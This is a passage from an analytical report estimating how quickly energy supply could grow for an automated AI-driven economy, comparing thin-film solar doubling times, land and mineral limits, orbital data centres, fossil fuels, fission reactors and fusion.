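| Distance from panels to users | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, materials at their thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
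| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

At 1,000 km, the wiring, converters and power line account for almost two-thirds of the energy, and the panels for only 17%. Placing factories near the panels would therefore save more energy than making the film even thinner. Over long distances, batteries shorten the payback time because they let the line carry a steady current instead of the midday peak, which would require about 2.5 times as much conductor.

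For most inputs, Binder counts the electricity used to make materials as the fuel needed to generate it (aluminium, for example, is counted at 76 MJ per kilogram), but counts the system's output as electricity. This choice is conservative, because counting electricity on both sides would shorten the payback time.

### From payback time to doubling time

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow the power supply to double every 7.2 days if the factories that made it took no energy to build. The energy used to build a factory hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, because it is spread over decades of production. But in an economy growing by 5% a day, the average factory is only 20 days old, so that energy is spread over far fewer products.

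Binder includes the factories with the equation

T × g + S × g² = 1

Here g is the growth rate per day, T is the payback time without factories, and S measures how much energy the factories take. To find S, Binder estimates how long each plant must run before the energy used to make its products equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes metal with 62 terajoules of embodied energy a year, so it breaks even after about 16 days. Aluminium smelting adds 3.0 days to the payback time, and multiplying the two numbers gives about 46. Adding the results for all 36 processes gives an S of 154.

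With T at 10.4, the equation gives a growth rate of 5.4% a day and a doubling time of 13 days. Delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days, because manufacturers have to spend energy on materials and factories before the new panels produce power. Refining copper takes about a week, and most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build. A solar field finished at sunset also generates nothing until morning.

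Distance affects the doubling time proportionally less than the payback time. With storage, moving the users from 1,000 km away to beside the panels cuts the payback time from 10.4 to 4.3 days, but the doubling time only from 16 to 10 days. Even if every step in the supply chain involved 12 days of transport or waiting, the doubling time would stay at about a month or less.

### How reliable is the two-week estimate?

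Binder developed the design with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the size and construction time of the factories. Only a large error in the factory estimates would change the conclusion. If the factories took twice as much energy, the doubling time before delays would rise from 13 days to 16, and if they took ten times as much, to about 31.

Binder also checked the design's equipment against the input-output tables. Per unit of output, most of today's key plants weigh one to six times as much as those in the design, and two weigh less. The largest gap is in trucking, where today's vehicles take 19 times as long to break even as the design's round-the-clock fleet. If the design used as much equipment as today's economy throughout, the doubling time would be 32 days.

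The calculation depends on panels with two perovskite layers, which manufacturers don't yet make at scale. Such cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Binder expects 22% to 25% for complete panels and assumes 25%. That figure is plausible, since Philipps and Warmuth report almost 25% for the best commercial silicon panels. Making the panels last a year outdoors in a thin plastic film is harder, because moisture damages perovskite.

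A shorter panel life would matter little at the fastest growth rates. If the power supply doubled every 16 days, only about 2% of the panels would be more than three months old. But if doubling took a year, robots would have to replace most of the film several times in that year.

The batteries rely on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 in a year. Binder estimates that simpler catalysts would lower the efficiency to about 50%, which is a small loss. The amount of storage may be a bigger problem. The energy allotted to batteries is enough to build storage for about 12 hours of average output, which would last a night but not a week of cloud or a dark winter. Users would need more panels and batteries, power lines to distant sunny regions, or factories that could stop in bad weather.

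Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Binder's design as the only public example its writers know of that works out the engineering of a future technology from explicit assumptions about AI. It suggests that similar studies put more emphasis on those assumptions and vary them. Binder assumes plentiful robot labour and decades of engineering progress, but doesn't estimate how long AI researchers would need to make that progress. In the earlier growth model, electricity generation doubles twice in about six years. If a reliable perovskite film took longer than that to develop, those first doublings would have to use panels much like today's.

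The estimate also covers only the power system. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains and more complex factories. If the rest of the economy still used today's methods, even free energy would allow a doubling only every five and a half months.

### What living things show

Some plants and microbes are solar-powered systems that copy themselves quickly. The fastest algae and cyanobacteria double every few hours in good conditions, and duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a couple of days. The laws of physics therefore allow a solar-powered system to produce the energy needed to copy itself in less than a year.

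Fruit flies are poor evidence of how fast an energy supply can grow, because they live on food that plants have already grown. Writers still often use them and other animals to estimate how quickly a machine economy could copy itself. In its introduction to an interview with Carl Shulman, 80,000 Hours notes that some complex biological systems copy themselves in days and suggests that every few months could be a conservative estimate for a machine economy.

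A power system has to generate electricity, send energy hundreds of kilometres and build steel mills, and even duckweed does none of these. Epoch AI accepts that fast-growing organisms prove physical things can double quickly, but calls the comparison weak evidence about AI, partly because people can argue endlessly over which organism to choose.

Very small machines might combine some of the speed of microbes with the abilities of industry. If they still had to store power overnight and send it long distances, they would need much the same batteries and wires, and Binder expects that they would also take weeks to double. If they instead used power where they collected it, the thickness of the panels would limit how fast the energy supply could grow, and Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

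## How much power could solar panels supply, on the ground and in orbit?

Solar panels on about a million square kilometres of sunny ground, an area the size of Egypt, could supply an average of 20 TW of electricity, six times what the world consumes now. Covering all the world's land would raise that to at most 6,000 TW. Factories would have to double their yearly output of panels about four times before the world could add 1 TW of average power a year. Panels in orbit get much more sunlight, but independent estimates in late 2026 still put the cost of computing in orbit well above that on the ground.

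### Land for 1, 20 and 100 TW

At a sunny site, a 25%-efficient panel like the one in Binder's design delivers an average of 40 watts per square metre. Solar farms leave gaps between rows so the panels don't shade one another. If panels cover half the ground, each square metre of land yields an average of 20 watts.

| Average power | Panel area | Land area | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 25,000 km² | 50,000 km² | Slovakia |
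| 20 TW | 500,000 km² | 1 million km² | Egypt |
| 100 TW | 2.5 million km² | 5 million km² | Just over half the Sahara |

Europe gets about a quarter less sunlight than such a site, so each area would need to be about a third larger there. Using panels with 20% efficiency would increase the area by another quarter.

Deserts have enough room for all three. Supplying 100 TW would take a third as much land as the world's crops, which cover about 16 million square kilometres. Grazing takes up about twice as much land as crops. Most deserts are far from today's cities, but an automated economy could build its factories and data centres beside the panels. Dark panels absorb more sunlight than sand does, which adds to the heat the Earth has to shed.

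The world has 149 million square kilometres of land. Covering all of it with panels, with no gaps between them, would yield 6 PW at 40 watts per square metre. This is a generous upper bound, because it assumes desert sunlight everywhere, even in Siberia and Antarctica.

In an interview with Rob Wiblin, Carl Shulman suggests harvesting 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would give each person about a million watts, enough to run 50,000 AI systems as energy-efficient as the brain. The 6 PW from covering all land is only 3.4% of incoming sunlight, so reaching Shulman's range would require panels at sea or much more efficient panels. Panels with two light-absorbing layers have a theoretical efficiency limit of about 46%, which would raise the maximum output from covering all land to 11 PW.

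### How far panel and battery output has to grow

Solar generation rose by 68 GW of average power in 2025. Adding 1 TW a year would require 15 times that increase, or 3.9 doublings. At the solar market's recent growth of about 27% a year, each doubling takes 2.9 years, so reaching 1 TW a year would take about 11 years. The solar entrepreneur Casey Handmer told Patel that output doubles every two to two and a half years, and at that pace it would take eight to ten years.

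Battery production would have to grow by about as much, doubling three or four times. Storing 12 to 24 hours of output for each new terawatt would take 12 to 24 TWh of batteries, and factories made very roughly 1.5 to 2 TWh of lithium-ion batteries in 2025, mostly for vehicles. Battery pack prices fell by an average of about 15% a year, from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to around $110 in 2025.

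Estimates of how quickly panels get cheaper differ widely. Handmer estimates that the price falls 43% with each doubling of cumulative production. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, 2025) gives about 20%. Over four doublings, Handmer's rate would cut the price by 89% and Google's by 59%.

Handmer says panels cost about 8 cents a watt without tariffs, while a finished solar farm costs about a dollar a watt, so even free panels would lower the total by only about 8%. The rest pays for frames, wiring, power electronics, labour, land and permits. Robots could lower several of these costs, but they could not shorten the time a permit takes. Handmer complains that a solar farm on empty private land in the United States can need a four-year environmental review.

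### Keeping accelerators running on sunlight

A solar-powered data centre needs storage for the night and extra panels for winter and long spells of cloud. In Germany, panels generate roughly a sixth as much in December as in June, so the number of panels a data centre would need there depends largely on winter output.

Handmer describes a system in Texas that would power 1 MW of computers 99.99% of the time. Panels there produce about a quarter of their rated power on average, so 4 MW of panels would be enough if every day were the same. To allow for bad weather, Handmer multiplies this by 2.5, to 10 MW, and adds 24 MWh of batteries. The system takes about 10 acres, so powering 5 GW of computers would take 50,000 acres, or 200 square kilometres. This land estimate is optimistic, because 10 MW of panels would cover almost all of the 10 acres. If panels covered only half the ground, the system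 would need about twice the land.

Owners could instead use a generator in bad weather, or shut down some computers. Patel cites an estimate by the blogger Austin Vernon that generators able to supply 10% of the power in winter would cut the number of panels needed by 60%. Handmer mentions a study with the energy company Scale Microgrids that proposed 90% solar power and 10% gas, but he thinks data centres could run entirely on solar.

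The best choice depends on the price of the computers. A data centre costs $35 million to $60 million per megawatt, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). The table compares four ways to supply the same computing, assuming solar farms cost $1 a watt, installed batteries $200 per kilowatt-hour and generators $1 million per megawatt.

| Way of running 1 MW of computing | Panels | Batteries | Cost beyond the original data centre |
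|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and batteries alone | 10 MW | 24 MWh | $15 million |
| Gas supplies a tenth of the power | 4 MW | 24 MWh | $10 million, plus fuel |
| Computers stop a tenth of the time, with 11% more of them | 4.4 MW | 27 MWh | $14–16 million |
| Computers run only in sunshine, with four times as many | 4 MW | None | $109–184 million |

Running only in sunshine is far too expensive, because most of the computers would be idle most of the time. Shutting them down for the worst tenth of the year costs about as much as buying enough panels to keep them running through it. Gas is the cheapest option. At $4 per gigajoule, fuel for a tenth of the year's power costs roughly $30,000 a year. If accelerators became much cheaper, letting them stop would become the better choice.

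Operators can also run their computers at reduced power instead of stopping them. Handmer notes that cutting computers' power a lot lowers their output only slightly, and Luo and colleagues found the same effect when their server worked on one problem at a time. If three dark days are forecast, an operator could cut power by 5% early instead of by 50% later. A solar farm sized for winter also has spare power for most of the year, which its operator could sell to a nearby town or use to smelt metal.

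Handmer's main argument for solar is that AI companies care more about getting power soon than about its price, and gas turbines are sold out for years. Handmer expected most data centres breaking ground in 2027 to run mainly on solar power. The long queues for turbines support the claim that turbines are scarce, but they also show that many buyers still prefer to wait for gas.

### When minerals would run short

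Binder has estimated how much of each element the thin perovskite solar system described earlier would need per unit of average power. Dividing today's reserves of an element by that amount gives the average power at which those reserves would run out.

| Element | Main use in the design | Reserves run out at | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing layers | 60 TW | Perovskite without caesium |
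| Iodine | Light-absorbing layers | 70 TW | Iodine from seawater, at a higher cost |
| Tin | Thin layers of the panel | 480 TW | Titanium dioxide in some layers |
| Nickel | Batteries | 540 TW | Other kinds of battery |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 TW | Aluminium |

Reserves are only what companies can mine profitably now, so they grow when prices rise or mining improves. Binder expects copper to become a limit only once panels cover most of the world's land, but Binder's own figures suggest the limit would come sooner, since known copper resources, including those too costly to mine today, would run out at 1.7 PW. Aluminium, which is far more abundant, could replace most of the copper.

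The rate of mining could become a limit long before reserves run out. A 100 TW system would need 9 million tonnes of iodine, about 260 years of present production. The panels in Binder's design last only a year, so the system would need that much new iodine every year unless robots recycled nearly all of it.

Silicon panels don't need iodine or caesium, but their electrical contacts contain silver. Solar manufacturers already use about a quarter as much silver as the world's mines produce. To make 15 times as many panels as today, they would have to use much less silver in each one or replace it with copper.

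### Sunlight and heat in orbit

A satellite that orbits above the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that a panel there can receive up to eight times as much energy a year as one on the ground at a middle latitude. Van Berkel estimates that panels in orbit would deliver about 400 watts per square metre, ten times the 40 watts from panels at a sunny site on the ground. Panels in orbit would also need little or no battery storage.

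Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat in the computers. With no air or water to carry the heat away, a satellite has to radiate it from a surface whose size follows from the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

area = power ÷ (εσT⁴ − absorbed heat)

Here T is the radiator's temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin⁴. The emissivity, ε, is the radiation the surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. The table is based on assumed values of 0.9 for ε and 65 watts absorbed per square metre, mostly infrared from the Earth. A flat radiator emits from both faces, so the area of its panels is only half the emitting area.

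| Radiator temperature | Net heat lost per m² | Emitting area for 1 MW | Radiator panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 350 W | 2,900 m² | 1,440 m² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 540 W | 1,850 m² | 930 m² |
| 370 K (97 °C) | 890 W | 1,120 m² | 560 m² |

Temperature matters so much because the heat a radiator emits rises with the fourth power of its temperature. Van Berkel's calculation uses 370 K, a temperature at which SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says GPUs are designed to run. The radiator has to be cooler than the chips for heat to flow into it, so 330 K is probably more realistic with today's hardware.

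Turyshev's *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) allows 2,500 square metres of radiators and 5,640 square metres of solar panels for 1 MW of computing. The radiator area is close to the table's figure for 300 K. In both calculations, the radiators are smaller than the solar panels, so cooling is possible, but the radiators add mass that rockets have to lift.

### Radiation and links between satellites

Radiation wears out chips and flips bits in their memory and logic. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested one of Google's AI chips, a Trillium TPU, in a proton beam. They expect a chip in orbit behind 10 mm of aluminium to receive about 750 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years. In the test, the chip's memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently from accumulated radiation at doses up to 15,000 rads.

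Silent errors are harder to manage. The TPU made roughly one undetected error per 17 rads, or about nine a year in orbit. That hardly matters when a chip is answering separate questions, but if 100,000 chips trained one model together, an error would occur somewhere every 36 seconds. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including using error-correcting memory, repeating critical calculations and saving progress regularly.

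Training also requires fast connections between chips. Google's design would fly 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, some only 100 to 200 metres apart, and link them by laser. Van Berkel compares 8,000 satellites with 8,000 racks in a ground-based data centre. With just one link per rack, half the racks could send data to the other half over 4,000 paths at once. A three-dimensional grid of satellites would have about 400 such paths, and a flat grid about 90. Van Berkel concludes that running finished models in orbit may be feasible, but that training the largest ones there is unlikely to compete with training on the ground.

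### What companies have planned and tested

SpaceX has the largest plan. On November 25, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised it to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind. Each would be 70 to 75 metres wide or long (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* gives deadlines of November 2033 for the first launches, 2035 for a tenth of the satellites and November 2038 for half.

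The licence is weak evidence that SpaceX will build them all. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, points out that SpaceX had to post no bond, and that the FCC accepted its plan for avoiding debris only below 600 km, although nearly all the satellites would fly higher. Canales expects a pilot fleet at most. (Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence.)

Other companies have made more progress on chips for use in orbit than on fleets of satellites. On December 1, NVIDIA unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin computers that it redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). *Space-CIM* (2026) describes the first use of an H100 in orbit, which included training a very small language model. Google plans a test mission for its design, Project Suncatcher, in 2027.

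*The Case for Space-Based Particle Colliders* (2026) describes a proposal by the start-up Starcloud for a 5 GW data centre with solar panels 4 km on each side. Blue Origin has asked to launch 51,600 data-centre satellites, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026). Chinese state media have announced plans for an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030.

### Launching 100 GW a year

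Musk aims to launch a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kW of computing per tonne, which would add 100 GW a year. This assumes that satellites weigh 10 kg per kilowatt of computing. SpaceX's current Starlink satellites weigh about 20 kg per kilowatt of solar power, according to van Berkel's figures, and Turyshev's design weighs 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt of computing.

Musk's goal would take 5,000 launches a year of SpaceX's largest rocket, Starship, if each carried 200 tonnes and the equipment weighed 10 kg per kilowatt, as he assumes. At 40 kg per kilowatt, it would take 20,000. Starship has so far reached orbit only twice. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that US authorities have approved or cleared, enough to carry 2.9 GW of computing at Musk's figure or 0.7 GW at 40 kg per kilowatt.

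### Would orbit be cheaper?

The case for orbit depends on much cheaper launches. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launch prices could fall to $200 a kilogram by about 2035 if SpaceX made around 180 Starship launches a year. Launching a satellite built like a Starlink would then cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life, compared with the $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt that US data centres pay for power each year. The $810 excludes the cost of building the satellite.

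According to Turyshev, the buildings, power equipment and cooling that a satellite would replace on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. To compete, a satellite that weighs 40 kg per kilowatt has to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 a kilogram to build and launch. Launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs about $3,400 a kilogram. If that fell to $200, manufacturers would have to build the satellite for no more than $50 to $800 a kilogram.

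Mass production may make that possible, since a new car costs around $20 a kilogram, but satellites have never been that cheap. In four independent cost models reviewed by Canales, computing in orbit costs from about 1.5 to over three times as much as on the ground. On these figures, Musk's October 2025 prediction that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years looks very unlikely to come true.

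Free sunlight can't make up much of the difference. Van Berkel puts the energy bill of a 1 GW data centre at $0.6 billion a year, compared with $35 billion to $60 billion to build it. Orbit would make more sense if companies couldn't get land, permits or grid connections on the ground at any reasonable price.

An automated economy could make rockets and satellites far more cheaply, but launching them would still take fuel. A Starship burns very roughly 300 MJ of methane for each kilogram it lifts. Satellites weighing 10 to 40 kg per kilowatt would need one to five months to generate as much energy as their launch fuel contained. On the ground, Binder's solar film could within days generate as much energy as was used to make and install it.

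Worn-out satellites could also become a problem at this scale. They last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere, leaving particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burning up each year changed temperatures high in the atmosphere by 1.5 °C. Musk's goal would eventually mean a hundred times that mass burning up each year.

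## How much could fossil fuels, fission and fusion supply?

The world's fossil fuel reserves could supply 20 TW of heat for about 65 years, or 100 TW for 13, but burning them would cause severe warming. Ordinary nuclear reactors generating 10 TW of electricity would use up the known uranium in less than four years, while breeder reactors could run on it for about two centuries. Fusion fuel would last even longer, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid.

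### How long oil, gas and coal would last

Proved reserves are about 1,730 billion barrels of oil, 188 trillion cubic metres of gas and 1,055 billion tonnes of coal. The table converts these to energy using typical heat contents. Its figures for present use are from the Energy Institute.

| | Energy in reserves | Years at 2025's rate of use | Years if it alone supplied 20 TW | Years if it alone supplied 100 TW |
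|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 10,500 EJ | 52 | 17 | 3.3 |
| Gas | 6,800 EJ | 45 | 11 | 2.2 |
| Coal | 23,500 EJ | 142 | 37 | 7.5 |
| All three | 40,800 EJ | 79 | 65 | 13 |

The total is close to an older estimate from Germany's geological survey, BGR, whose *Energy Study 2014. Reserves, Resources and Availability of Energy Resources* (2014) put all energy reserves, including nuclear fuel, at 37,646 EJ.

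Much more fuel lies in deposits that companies can't yet extract at a profit. Binder cites over 10,000 billion tonnes of recoverable coal and 790 trillion cubic metres of gas, which would make the total stock more than six times as large as the reserves. But if fossil fuels supplied all the world's energy and use doubled every year, the total stock would last only 8.2 years, compared with 5.6 years for the reserves alone.

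Oil would run out first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels so far, and Binder estimates that about 500 billion of them, a third, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist now. Doubling the buildings and equipment would take another 500 billion barrels, or 700 to 1,000 billion including the oil burned in the meantime for transport and heat. Binder estimates that 1,500 billion barrels are still recoverable, slightly less than the reserves that governments report. Oil would therefore run out when the economy was 2.5 to 3 times its present size. The fourfold figure mentioned earlier appears to count only the oil that goes into equipment. Gas would last until the economy had grown about tenfold.

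These limits apply to today's production methods. One of Binder's readers pointed out that companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, and electric trucks and excavators would need no oil.

Fuel supply is a bigger obstacle than building power plants. A gas plant needs little material and can be built in two or three years, although turbine makers are sold out for longer than that. But supplying 100 TW would mean extracting six times as much fuel as the world does now, from deeper and poorer deposits. Binder estimates that coal mines would need 2.5 times as much machinery per tonne by the time the stock of equipment had grown fivefold.

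### Carbon dioxide and carbon capture

Energy use released 35.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the Energy Institute, or 69 million tonnes per exajoule of fossil fuel. Supplying 20 TW with the same mix of fossil fuels would release 44 billion tonnes a year, and supplying 100 TW would release about 220 billion. Climate scientists' central estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so at 100 TW the Earth would warm by about 0.1 °C every year. Coal makes up most of the fossil fuel reserves and emits more per unit of energy than oil or gas, so burning all the reserves would release about 3,400 billion tonnes. That would add roughly 1.5 °C to the approximately 1.4 °C of warming so far.

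Carbon capture would remove most of these emissions but would use up the fuel sooner. Equipment at a power plant typically captures around 90% of the carbon dioxide and raises fuel use by about a fifth. With capture everywhere, an economy that would otherwise burn 100 TW of fuel would emit about 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than the world emits today. The reserves would last 11 years instead of 13.

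Storing the captured gas would be harder. Companies would have to put about 240 billion tonnes underground each year, nearly 5,000 times what they capture now. Even compressed to a dense fluid, the gas would fill more than 50 times the volume of the world's annual oil production. Capture looks more useful at 20 TW, where it could cut emissions to about 5 billion tonnes, than for running a 100 TW economy on coal.

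### Ordinary reactors and breeders

Ordinary reactors get most of their heat by splitting uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which rarely splits in these reactors but can absorb a neutron and turn within days into plutonium-239, which splits easily. Every reactor makes some plutonium this way. A breeder makes more fuel than it consumes, so its operators can turn most of the uranium into fuel by reprocessing it repeatedly.

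The world's reactors generated 2,702 TWh in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026*. Rosatom Newsletter's *Uranium*, from the Russian state nuclear company, puts demand for uranium at 67,000 tonnes a year. That is 25 tonnes per TWh, so generating 10 TW would take about 2.2 million tonnes a year. At that rate, the 7.9 million tonnes of recoverable uranium identified by the International Atomic Energy Agency would last 3.7 years. Higher prices would encourage exploration, but even ten times as much uranium would last less than 40 years.

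Ordinary reactors split only about half a percent of mined uranium, but breeder reactors could in principle split nearly all of it. Allowing for losses in reprocessing, a common estimate is that breeders get 60 times as much energy from each tonne as ordinary reactors do, which would make the known uranium last 220 years at 10 TW.

Starting so many breeders would be difficult, because each needs a first load of fuel before it can make its own. At roughly 5 tonnes of plutonium or uranium-235 per gigawatt, a fleet averaging 10 TW would need about 60,000 tonnes, more than the 56,000 tonnes of uranium-235 in all known uranium. Beyond that supply, the fleet could grow only as fast as it bred spare plutonium, and designers of past breeders expected each doubling to take a decade or more. Breeders therefore suit an economy whose growth has slowed better than one that doubles every year.

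Seawater holds about 4.5 billion tonnes of uranium, enough to run ordinary reactors at 10 TW for 2,100 years or breeders for over 100,000. But each cubic metre contains only 3.3 milligrams, so to supply the ordinary reactors, collectors would have to extract all the uranium from 660,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, about 18 times the flow of all the world's rivers. Researchers have tested fibres that absorb uranium as currents carry water past them, but only on a small scale. Cost may be less of a problem than scale. At $500 a kilogram, several times the price of mined uranium in most years, the fuel would add 1.2 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour from an ordinary reactor and almost nothing to the cost of one from a breeder.

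The risks of fission would also grow with the number of reactors. Chernobyl and Fukushima, the two accidents that released the most radioactivity, happened in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At that rate, the 12,000 large reactors needed for 10 TW would have more than one such accident a year, so new designs would have to be far safer than the historical average. Breeder reactors add the risk that their plutonium could be used in weapons. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and a 10 TW fleet of breeders would contain tens of thousands of tonnes.

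### How fast countries can build reactors

When reactor construction peaked in the mid-1980s, countries connected about 30 GW of reactors a year. At the present average output of 83.7% of capacity, that pace would add 25 GW of average power each year, a little over a third of what solar added in 2025. Reaching 10 TW would take 400 years.

Reactor construction is slower now. RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, drawing on the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, reports that 4.4 GW of nuclear capacity was connected to the grid in 2025, 2.8 GW closed and construction began on 12 GW. Work began on 11 reactors that year. Only 2009 and 2010 had more construction starts in the last 40 years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. China has the most capacity under construction, with 37 reactors totalling about 42 GW,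 according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026).

Even the nuclear industry's own hopes for 2050 are well below 10 TW. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) gives a possible capacity of 1,457 GW that year, whose output would average about 1.2 TW.

Reactors completed between 2014 and 2023 took ten years to build on average, and the fastest Chinese ones took about six. Japan built two large reactors in about four years each in the 1990s, so much of today's delay comes from how companies organise the work. If construction starts doubled every year from 12 GW, and each reactor took five years to build, a fleet averaging 10 TW could be running in about 15 years, though ordinary reactors would be short of uranium by then.

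Small modular reactors could shorten construction further, because factories would make most of the parts. Technology companies have signed agreements to buy their power for data centres, but *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that none operates commercially in the United States. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2026) issued the first construction permit for a small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review.

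On November 9, 2026, the NRC also approved construction of four 80 MW Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) calls this the first American permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years. The review took 18 months, and the owners still need an operating licence to load fuel, according to Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026).

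Projects meant for data centres are further behind. Amazon has the right to buy power from the first 320 MW of Cascade, a planned Xe-100 plant in Washington state that could grow to 960 MW. As of November 30, the NRC had no permit application for it, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NANO Nuclear KRONOS* (2026) reports that the developer NANO Nuclear hopes to fuel its first microreactor in 2029 or 2030, but that its agreements with data centres are not binding. Costs remain high and some projects are in trouble, according to Young's *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (2026).

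Supplying 1 TW would take about 15,000 reactors the size of the Xe-100. Airbus and Boeing together delivered about 1,400 airliners in 2025. If factories built reactors at that rate, reaching 1 TW would take 11 years.

### Fusion fuel

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei. The easiest reaction combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, at more than 100 million degrees. It produces helium and a fast neutron, which carries 80% of the energy.

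Deuterium is plentiful in seawater, but tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years and hardly exists in nature. A fusion plant generating 1 GW of electricity would burn about 140 kilograms of tritium a year. The world's civilian stock is roughly 30 kilograms, most of it a by-product of Canadian fission reactors, and would run that plant for less than three months.

Fusion plants would therefore have to make their own tritium. Neutrons from the fusion reactions would strike a blanket of lithium around the plasma (the hot gas in which fusion takes place) and split lithium-6 nuclei into tritium and helium. Each fusion reaction burns one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron. Because some neutrons escape or hit other materials, designers plan to add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when struck by one. Nobody has yet run a complete blanket that makes more tritium than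 a plant would burn.

If tritium-breeding blankets work, known lithium resources of 115 million tonnes would supply fusion plants generating 10 TW for 2,700 years. Lithium-6 makes up about 7% of natural lithium by weight, so these plants would use the lithium-6 from about 43,000 tonnes of lithium a year, less than a fifth of what mines now produce. The rest of the lithium would still be usable in batteries.

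### From energy gain to electricity

Reports of fusion breakthroughs usually give the energy gain, which is the fusion energy divided by the energy that heats the fuel. In April 2025, the National Ignition Facility in California got 8.6 MJ of fusion energy from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of about four. Its lasers drew around 300 MJ from the grid to produce that light, so the fusion energy was about 3% of the electricity used.

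A fusion power plant needs a gain well above one. Suppose 50 MW of heating produces 500 MW of fusion power, a gain of ten. The plant then has 550 MW of heat, which turbines could turn into 220 MW of electricity. If the heating equipment is 50% efficient, it uses 100 MW of that electricity, and magnets, pumps and cooling might use another 70 MW, leaving 50 MW to sell. At a gain of five, the same plant would use more electricity than it made.

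ITER, the international experiment under construction in France, is meant to reach a gain of ten but will not generate electricity. Under its 2024 schedule, research starts in 2034 and operation with deuterium and tritium starts in 2039. China plans to finish a smaller machine called BEST in 2027.

Private companies have set earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has been aiming to switch on its SPARC experiment in 2027 and to follow it with a 400 MW power plant in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. Helion's design uses deuterium and helium-3 and draws electricity directly from the plasma's magnetic field, which could avoid the losses in turbines. The 2028 date is very ambitious for a technology that has yet to power a grid, and fusion companies have often missed their deadlines.

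### Which delays could automation shorten?

Construction and engineering would probably speed up the most. Robots could work day and night and inspect every weld as they made it, and AI engineers could finish a design before construction began, avoiding the late changes that have delayed many reactors. All the main energy sources could in principle take only days or weeks to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Even so, Binder chose solar over fission for the fast-growing power system because large nuclear plants take too long to build, and Binder expects fusion plants to take even longer.

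A shortage of tritium would limit the first fusion plants more than later ones. If each plant needed 5 kilograms of tritium to start, the present stock could start about six. But a 1 GW plant that made 5% more tritium in its blanket than it burned would gain 7 kilograms a year, so it could supply enough to start another plant in about nine months. Fission reactors could also make extra tritium for the first plants.

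Materials tests are harder to speed up. Fast neutrons knock atoms out of place in a fusion plant's inner wall, and engineers need to know how years of this damage will affect it. No existing source reproduces a fusion plant's neutrons at full strength, and the one planned in Spain is not due to operate until the 2030s. AI could predict some of the damage and choose better alloys, but engineers would still have to check its predictions. Tests could be shorter if plants used walls that lasted only a year and robots replaced them, but this would produce more radioactive scrap.

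Licensing depends mostly on what people will accept. The recent American reviews took little more than a year, and AI could prepare and check the documents faster. Critics already worry that reviews are too fast, and Udinmwen quotes a complaint that the Texas permit meant "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date". AI could not shorten the wait if a regulator wanted to see a new reactor run safely for five years before approving thousands of copies.

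### The sources compared

The table shows how long each fuel would last at three levels of average electricity output, assuming that fossil fuel plants turn 40% of their heat into electricity. Solar uses no fuel, so its row gives land area instead. The heat that all these sources add to the Earth is a separate limit.

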